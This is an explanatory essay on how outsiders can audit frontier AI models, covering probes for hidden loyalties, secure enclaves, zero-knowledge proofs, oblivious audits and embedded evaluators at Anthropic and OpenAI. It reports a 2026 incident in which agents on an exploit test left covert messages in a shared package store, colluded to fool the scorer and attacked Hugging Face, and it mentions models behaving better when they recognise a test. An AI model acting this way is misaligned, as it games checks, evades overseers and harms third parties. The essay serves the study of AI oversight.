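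But an unreliable tool can still provide a lead. Suppose a probe suggests that a model reacts unusually to one politician's name. The probe may be wrong, but the auditor now knows whom to ask about, which is what Lamerton and Roger's auditors needed before they could detect anything. The auditor can ask the model about that politician and compare its answers with those about similar politicians. If the suspicion is false, the auditor has lost some time. But the auditor can't clear a model on the grounds that the probe found nothing, since the loyalty might be of a kind the probe doesn't detect.

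Lindsey also argues that these tools are worth working on despite their faults because unwritten reasoning is growing, as AISI also reported. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Auditors with only black-box access may therefore learn less about each new model than about the last.

### Which questions need internals

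*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists users, civil society groups and outside researchers as having black-box access. Trusted third-party auditors usually have grey-box access, and regulators have grey-box or white-box access. Black-box access is often enough to answer questions about what a system does to people, provided the auditors can send enough queries.

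Sometimes more access wouldn't settle the matter. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica and the developer were using different definitions of fairness, and a court could not have determined which one to adopt by examining activations.

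| Audit question | What the auditor needs most |
|---|---|
| Does the system treat two groups differently? | Many outputs and an agreed definition of fairness |
| Could the model help with a dangerous task? | Outputs from a helpful-only version, and fine-tuning |
| Did the company pass on the model's real answers? | An ordinary account, or activations if the public can't use the model |
| Is the model telling a familiar kind of lie? | A way to check the facts, or activations from one layer |
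| Does the model behave better because it recognises a test? | Reasoning traces they can edit, and activations for what it doesn't write down |
| Did someone train the model to serve a hidden purpose? | The training data, and probably activations |
| Is the model free of every hidden purpose? | No current method can establish this |

A developer can answer the first two questions without giving anyone access to the model's activations, so withholding activations harms the public little in those cases. The developer still has to provide enough queries and a version of the model without safeguards, which some evaluators don't get. Withholding activations does more harm when an auditor is looking for deception or a hidden purpose, because a model can behave well in every conversation the auditor thinks to try.

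An auditor who is looking for a hidden purpose in a model and can get only one thing should probably ask for the training data rather than the activations. Lamerton and Roger's monitor needed only 100 conversations at a time to find suspicious ones, and the search required no knowledge of how the model works. The developer could run the auditor's search on its own computers instead of handing over a copy of the data, but the auditor would then need a way to check that the search had covered all of it.

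## Letting outsiders inspect a model they cannot copy

An auditor who searches a model's activations or training data needs access to what the developer guards most closely, and anyone with that access could leak it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Engineers have since designed ways for outsiders to examine a model without receiving a copy.

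### The risks that evaluators add

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, held three workshops on these risks with AI companies, evaluators and security experts. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that developers decide on access case by case, security expectations are inconsistent and the field has no common vocabulary. For example, Charnock and colleagues classify access to activations as white-box, while RUSI's glossary classifies a limited view of them as grey-box.

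RUSI's Access-Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. A medium rating means the access helps, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly. The table covers five of the eight risks, with a dash where the matrix has no rating.

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Getting round safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials |
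|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Internals, to read | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Internals, to change | Medium | – | High | Medium | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Low | High | Medium |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tools and connections | – | – | Medium | – | – |
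| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | High |

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall, because it also rates high for the three risks left out here: tampering, use of the model to cause harm, and access that continues after it should have ended. Access to training data, which is probably the best place to look for a hidden loyalty, also has two high ratings.

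These ratings are expert judgements, not counts of incidents. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and Google supported the project. Still, the risk from stolen credentials is easy to understand, because a thief with an evaluator's password can reach whatever the evaluator can. In August 2025 hackers stole login tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to take data from companies that had connected it to their Salesforce systems. Hurel and colleagues recommend hardware security keys and credentials that expire automatically, which don't limit what an auditor can find.

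### Why an inspection can look like a theft

Limits on outgoing data are harder to reconcile with an audit. They slow the theft of a model's weights, but they also hinder an auditor who wants to export a full record of the model's activations, which can be larger than the weights.

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has weights that take up 1 terabyte (TB). If it has 100 layers, and each layer produces 10,000 activations of 2 bytes for every token, it produces 100 × 10,000 × 2 = 2 million bytes, or 2 megabytes (MB), of activations per token. An auditor who runs 1,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each and saves all the activations collects 2 TB, twice the size of the model.

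If the network limits outgoing data to 100 gigabytes a day, a thief needs ten days to copy the weights, and the auditor needs 20 days to copy the activations. Raising the limit would speed up both. Exempting the auditor's account would be risky too, because a thief with access to the account could send out the weights in encrypted files that look just like encrypted activations.

But the auditor may not need all those numbers. Suppose they want a probe's estimate, for each token, of whether the model suspects it is being tested. If the probe runs alongside the model, the auditor can take away just one 2-byte score per token, or 2 MB in total, which is a millionth of the original amount. Designs for secure inspection therefore run the analysis where the model is and release only the results.

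Even small results can reveal details of the model. A simple probe has one weight for each activation it reads, so an auditor who leaves with the probe, rather than only its scores, learns the width of the layer it reads.

### Working on site or through an API

The most direct way to bring the analysis to the model is to have the auditor work at the developer's office, on the developer's computer. The developer checks what leaves the room. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes two related precautions. A clean room is an isolated environment for analysing sensitive information, and a clean team is a group of people who see confidential material but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions.

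On-site inspection is common in nuclear power, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out, but most outside evaluations of AI have not reached developers' live internal systems. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation preferable but not yet feasible. Staff from a few evaluators have since worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The developer still has to trust these people not to pass on what they remember, and the auditor has to take it on trust that the computer in the room runs the model that customers use.

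An auditor can also work remotely, through an API that offers a few chosen operations on the model's internals. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed one that would let auditors record activations, steer the model and calculate gradients with respect to the input. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) adds that auditors could see which of the model's specialised parts, called experts, handled each token.

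The software for this already works on large open models. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool from AISI, completed a test evaluation on Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters, in just under two minutes. On Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, it took less than four and a half minutes, using four machines instead of one. The tool reads and changes only the residual stream, the activations that each layer adds to and passes on. An auditor would need extra functions to study other parts of the calculation.

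A developer that runs such an API has to make sure nobody can copy the model by combining permitted operations. It can watch every request for signs of extraction, but then it also sees the auditor's questions.

### Why auditors have secrets too

Auditors need to keep their test questions out of a model's training data, so Bucknall and colleagues call for mutual privacy, which protects the secrets of both the auditor and the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. Some test questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those about unpublished weaknesses in a country's computer networks.

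The scoring method can be worth hiding too. Suppose a company knows that an evaluator will count how many scam messages its classifier catches, but not how many legitimate messages it blocks. The company could make the classifier block nearly every message and get an excellent score.

Some developers promise not to keep customers' requests, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not send the fully private set through the company's API.

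Secrecy about how evaluators test a model can also make the evaluation worse. After METR tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits. The developer and evaluator could also work together on practice questions, with the evaluator keeping the final ones secret. If the public can't see the questions either, an accreditation body could check that the evaluator does good work.

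A neutral person could protect both sides by examining the model and the questions and reporting only the result, but both sides would have to trust that person. *Auditor in a box* proposes giving the job to an open-source language model running in a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator cannot read.

### How a secure enclave works

Trask and colleagues explain how an enclave can run one party's secret test on another party's secret model:

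1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory. Someone who reads the memory from outside sees only scrambled data.
3. As each piece of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report of these hashes. This is called attestation.
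4. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. Each also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old one.
5. The developer then sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down. The temporary key disappears.

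A matching hash is useful only if the parties know what the software does. If its source code is public and always compiles to an identical program, anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes. But the developer may not want to publish the code that runs its model, and without seeing that code, the auditor can't rule out that it sends the questions to the developer.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts call only functions on an approved list. An approved function might multiply two tables of numbers, but it could not open a network connection. The auditor doesn't learn how the developer combines these functions, but knows that none of them can send the auditor's questions out.

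Relying on an enclave still means trusting its manufacturer. Some of the chip's own software is closed, and someone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could fake a report from the enclave. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, adds that enclaves typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This weakness matters most if the company that owns the building where the chip is kept has a reason to cheat.

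Enclaves can partly verify a search of training data. The chip could sign a statement that the auditor's search covered every file in a particular dataset. This wouldn't prove that the dataset included everything the developer used, because the developer could have removed incriminating files first.

Customers can benefit from signed reports too. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system that publishes test results in a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using complies.

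### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026 Google announced the first "double-blind" evaluation of a leading company's closed model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using reserved questions that no model had ever processed. AVERI decrypted and graded the answers itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

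Neither evaluator saw the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But AVERI had to trust Google more than the ideal design requires. Google owned the model, operated the cloud and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its code for running Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it would have been too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or limit it to the approved list. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact build of the operating system. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

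The test was still a big advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and AISI. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that trial used only public material. It tested the old GPT-2 model on a benchmark with five rows. Bucknall and colleagues note that the evaluators could also see the model's architecture.

Encryption should add little overhead. Trask and colleagues cite a figure of less than 5 per cent from the chip maker NVIDIA, but did not measure it themselves. Legal agreements and code review took more effort. Later evaluations could reuse some of that work, but only if developers accept common contracts and software.

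The public has learned little about Gemini from the exercise. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out. The evaluators tested only the model's answers. The enclave protected their questions but did not give them access to the model's activations.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

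Pour Demain has tried reading activations inside an enclave with GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil provided the enclave, report that encryption slowed the model by 6.7 per cent in ordinary use and by 33.4 per cent when AISI's tool was recording activations. They used timings from another model to trace the difference between the two figures.

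| How the model ran | Without encryption | With encryption | Slowdown from encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| With a time-saving shortcut switched off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| With the shortcut off and activations recorded | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

A graphics chip gets its instructions from the computer's main processor, and each token can take hundreds of them. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. The replay skips the code that copies out activations, so AISI's tool turns replay off. Each instruction then crosses the encrypted link between the two chips separately, but calculations inside the graphics chip still run at almost full speed.

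The last column understates how much the auditor's work slows down. Switching off the shortcut more than triples the running time even without encryption, and recording activations inside the enclave takes nearly five times as long as running the model normally outside it (2.168 / 0.445). That may be acceptable for a few thousand test conversations but not for every customer request. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the shortcut only for the layers an auditor wants to see.

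At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.1's weights take up about 0.74 TB, which is close to the size limit of current enclaves. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current enclaves are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Trask and colleagues plan to link many protected chips, which would require also encrypting the traffic between them.

A design presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, would add stricter control over what leaves. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* calls it a "glass-box" architecture because the auditor could look inside the model without taking its parameters. It has three parts:

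- An enclave would run the model and the analysis.
- A standard interface would offer the auditor useful measurements without revealing the raw parameters.
- A governed exit would restrict what the auditor could take away.

An auditor might ask for a probe's scores on layer 40 across 1,000 conversations. The interface would run the probe inside the enclave, and the exit would check that the output was 1,000 scores and not 20 gigabytes of activations before releasing it. If each audit could take out at most 1 gigabyte, copying a 1-terabyte model would require at least 1,000 audits.

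Limiting the size of the results does less to protect short secrets. Instructions for getting around a safeguard might fit on one page, so someone would also have to check what the results contained. If the developer did the checking, it could block an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret. The paper proposes three layouts that distribute trust differently between the parties. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but developers still have to build and test the interface. Pour Demain's trial tested similar functions and access controls, though on a model with no secrets to protect.

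### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer ran a stated calculation without revealing the model or relying on special hardware. For example, the lender that computes a score as 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years in the same job first publishes a commitment, a record that fixes the three weights without revealing them. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 5 and 4 years in her job receives a score of 49 (60 − 15 + 4) and a proof. Her software can use the proof to confirm that the committed formula gives 49 for her figures, without having access to the formula.

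Roughly speaking, the lender's computer turns each step of the calculation into an equation, combines the equations and shows that they hold at a randomly chosen point. If one step were false, the equations would fail at almost every point. The proof reveals nothing about the weights, but three well-chosen applicants could still work out the whole formula from their scores. A developer therefore needs to limit queries even if its proofs are perfect.

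Producing a proof for a language model has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. If a proof took 10,000 times as long as a ten-second answer, the customer would wait about 28 hours. Researchers have been narrowing the gap, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for leading models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

Proofs could be very useful for checking that customers get the model that evaluators tested. Anthropic has promised to develop a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that others can attribute them to a particular set of weights. Such a proof would reveal a substitution, but it wouldn't show whether the model was safe. It also wouldn't automatically keep the auditor's questions secret. The two proposals for zero-knowledge audits that Bucknall and colleagues examined both assumed that the developer could see the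 whole audit.

Another option is to rerun some requests and compare the answers. This takes much less computing, but whoever does it needs a trusted copy of the model. The answers can differ slightly even when nobody cheats, because graphics chips round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result.

### Hiding which answers count

An auditor who can't hide the questions may still be able to hide which answers will count toward the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) begins with a case that Reuters uncovered, in which Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public ad library for scams. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up. This made the library look cleaner, but Meta had not introduced a systematic filter for scams.

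A lender could cheat in a fairness test even more easily. Suppose the regulator allows a gap of 5 percentage points between the approval rates for men and women. The auditor submits applications from 200 men and 200 women, and the lender's model approves 124 men (62 per cent) and 110 women (55 per cent). If the lender reports four of the approved men as refused, the rate for men falls to 60 per cent, the gap narrows to 5 points, and the lender passes. In general, the lender needs at least as many false answers as the amount by which the gap exceeds the limit, multiplied by the size of the smaller group, here 0.02 × 200 = 4.

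The auditor can include some applications whose true results they already know, perhaps from submitting them earlier through ordinary accounts. Even if the lender can't recognise these applications, including 20 of them gives only about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of catching any of the four false answers.

Godinot and colleagues propose having the lender answer many more applications, say 40,000, without knowing which 400 the auditor will check. The lender records all the answers and sends the auditor a digest, which the auditor can use to detect any later change. The auditor then collects the 400 answers through private information retrieval, so the lender can't see which ones it chose.

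Suppose, for example, that the lender has only four answers, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the lender. The encryption allows arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them, so the lender can multiply each answer by the matching number and add up the results. The total is 1, the third answer, but only the auditor can decrypt it. The lender doesn't know which answer it has supplied. Handing over all 40,000 answers would also hide the auditor's choice, but it would give the auditor far more examples to use in copying the model.

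If half the 40,000 applicants are men, the lender must now falsify 400 answers to cut the overall gap to 5 points, but the gap among the 400 applicants who count could still exceed 5 points by chance. To leave a margin, the lender might remove the overall gap entirely by falsifying 1,400 answers, or 3.5 per cent of the total. The auditor's 20 checks would then catch the lender about 51 per cent of the time (1 − 0.965²⁰).

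This scheme suits a regulator that can force a company to answer tens of thousands of short questions. Godinot and colleagues present it for models that answer yes or no and discuss how to extend it to others. However, 40,000 long answers from a language model would cost much more to produce. The company still sees every question, so an evaluator with secret questions about biological weapons would need an enclave instead.

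### What has run on a real model

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those developers have deployed. The table shows the stage each design has reached.

| Design | Most advanced use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Leading closed models, by a few evaluators | Developers have to admit people to their offices and systems |
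| API for reading internals | Open models with up to a trillion parameters | Developers fear extraction, and auditors reveal their tests |
| Enclave for answers only | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on one chip | Larger models need many linked chips |
| Enclave for activations | GLM-5.1, an open model | Slow recording and limited memory |
| Full glass-box architecture | A design | Nobody has validated the complete system |
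| Zero-knowledge proofs | Research prototypes | Proofs for large models take too long |
| Oblivious audits | Experiments with yes-or-no classifiers | Companies have to answer many extra questions |

Some proposals are further off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training, while keeping the model and the tests secret.

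Neither of the two enclave experiments let outsiders read the activations of a secret model. Google's pilot protected a secret model but gave the evaluators only its answers, while Pour Demain read the activations of a model that anyone could download. A developer could combine the two approaches by putting one of its older closed models in an enclave and letting an auditor run probes on it. If something leaked, the developer would lose less than it would with its newest model, and the auditor would find out whether the approved measurements were enough for the audit.

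## Who decides what outsiders may see and publish

An auditor who works through an enclave or at a developer's office still needs an invitation. The developer usually decides who gets one, which questions they may investigate and what they may publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, agreed with them on seven questions and kept the right to redact their report.

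### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a short text, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some found that they could leave messages in a store of software packages they all used, and began working together to fool the test's automatic scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked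 Hugging Face* (2026).

Two of the three investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because their first two reports pointed out gaps in the data and OpenAI invited them back each time. Goyal and colleagues describe theirs as the only external investigation of the breach.

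The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid anything, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement excluded other questions:

- whether the breach was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
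- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs worked

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July.

A short list of questions was reasonable because nobody could have answered everything in six days, but anyone who wants to know whether the incident could happen again needs answers to the excluded questions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* examines why the company's safeguards failed. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check key findings. The three investigators did not see the report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

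### What the investigators could read and quote

OpenAI showed the investigators far more of its models' reasoning than it shows any customer, giving them about 1,300 transcripts with complete reasoning traces. The first 285 or so came from a search for signs of intrusion, a good way to find attackers but not to estimate how common they were. OpenAI later searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. During the last visit, the investigators also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that was organising many of the others.

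Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, although the agents were less reliable than human researchers. METR took no payment for the work but used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI.

The investigators could not query the main model, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. With access, they might have given an agent the same task with one detail changed, such as making it solvable, to see whether the agent still cheated. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This protects the public from a model that had just helped to hack another company, but it also prevents the most direct experiments on why the model did it. These agents had already escaped from one sealed environment, but a few supervised tests in another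 might still have been a reasonable compromise.

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Another seventy short quotations would hardly have helped anyone copy the model, although some might have revealed details of its design. Readers have to trust these paraphrases, which is a drawback when the question is what an agent intended. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they describe in the text.

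More worryingly, the investigators acknowledge in a footnote that concern about future investigations affected their judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR wants companies to keep inviting outsiders to investigate incidents, and the investigators knew that their work might discourage companies from doing so. OpenAI's power over future invitations therefore influenced the report without OpenAI needing to remove any text.

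### What evaluators agreed to in late 2026

OpenAI's usual terms had been stricter. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers needed written approval before publishing research, and OpenAI treated the outputs of unreleased models, and even the terms of the contract, as confidential. An evaluator bound by such a contract might be unable to tell readers that it was leaving something out.

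In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic then announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these arrangements.

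| Evaluator and company | Team and time | What they examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Their own assessments, with redactions only in categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
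| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | One report, after redactions, with nothing about internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Their findings, though OpenAI can redact them and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals during training | Some of what they learn, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's staff |

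The companies chose all these evaluators, and OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends. METR and Transluce accept free computing from the companies they assess, but no money. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside testers, whatever they find. Goodfire's position is less clear. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

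As written, Anthropic's terms are the most generous. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (Sizov, 2026) reports that METR's staff have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

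Transluce warns in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and whether it got it. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but thinks it breaks Altman's promise, and many safety researchers hold a similar view, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

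The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep a lot from the public, since the Hugging Face attack came mainly from such a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but the public won't learn the results. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone other than the company's managers will read them.

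Apollo Research accepted a different restriction. It can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An engineer who mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend because it was slowing down training may have misremembered, so a rule against publishing rumours is sensible. But if nobody kept a record, OpenAI alone decides whether the public hears about it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of the agreement.

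*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay makes sense while an attacker could still use the flaw, as with a jailbreak. It makes less sense for a finding that employees ignored a monitor's warnings, since publishing that would not help an attacker much.

### A conclusion without most of its evidence

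In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

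The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it concealed how close the result was. Readers learned how close only because an outsider had seen both versions. METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

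Anthropic removed more of the evidence from METR's own investigation. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They could publish an estimate of 1.9 times, based on benchmark scores. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

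Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That secrecy benefits Anthropic, and it may also benefit the public if rapid progress in AI is dangerous. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the redactions it would have made for commercial reasons alone. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which shows readers where the gaps are but doesn't let them check the reasoning.

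For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. The terms it announced on 15 October, two months after the work began, are narrower because each redaction must fit a category agreed in advance. Later reports will show how much more METR can publish under those terms.

### Whether invited evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a company would normally be considered unfit to audit it. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

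There is also evidence of METR's independence. It published a conclusion about the early-warning threshold that Anthropic probably did not welcome, and it disclosed the redactions. It does not depend on the companies' fees, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its ties to the industry exist partly because few people know how to assess these models, and many of them have worked together.

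But METR needs Anthropic's permission more than its money. The best evidence for this worry is METR's own footnote in the Hugging Face report. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners from the regulator work inside the largest banks. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic could end METR's access. Doing so would embarrass Anthropic, which limits this power, but an evaluator may still consider the risk of losing access when wording its findings.

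When a developer uses several evaluators, it can replace any one of them more easily, but each one is also easier to check. Anthropic, for example, works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. If one evaluator consistently found fewer problems than the others, outsiders could ask why. It would help more if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluators, so that an evaluator would not lose its next invitation by writing a harsh report.

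### Employees who talk to outsiders

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to explain things. The Hugging Face investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and Tomek Korbak was their technical contact. OpenAI later dismissed him and two other safety researchers. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they dealt with outsiders only as part of their jobs. According to the letter, OpenAI was still working out its rules during the inquiry, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

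The letter gives one side of a disputed dismissal, so it can't establish whether OpenAI treated the three fairly, but its argument about the effect on other employees doesn't depend on that. If employees can't tell which conversations with METR are allowed, the cautious ones will say as little as possible, and the evaluators will learn less even if the agreement promises them access to staff. The three ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, sees the dismissals as evidence of the dangers of self-policing.

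California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report something they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law by the company, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk that its activities create. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

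SB 53 may not protect an engineer on a product team who notices the same danger, though other employment laws might. The law also doesn't list METR among those to whom an employee can report, so an employee who gave METR a document without permission could not rely on SB 53 as someone who gave it to the attorney general could. One reason for the distinction is that a public authority has legal duties that a private charity lacks. But it means that embedded evaluators still depend on the company's permission for what its employees tell them.

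### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act lets regulators examine a general-purpose AI model without the provider's invitation. Article 91 allows the European Commission to demand documents and information from the provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying, or if there are signs of a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is probably broad enough to include activations, although the article does not mention them.

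A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can dispute whether a request is necessary, but it can't choose more sympathetic experts or limit the evaluation to questions it prefers.

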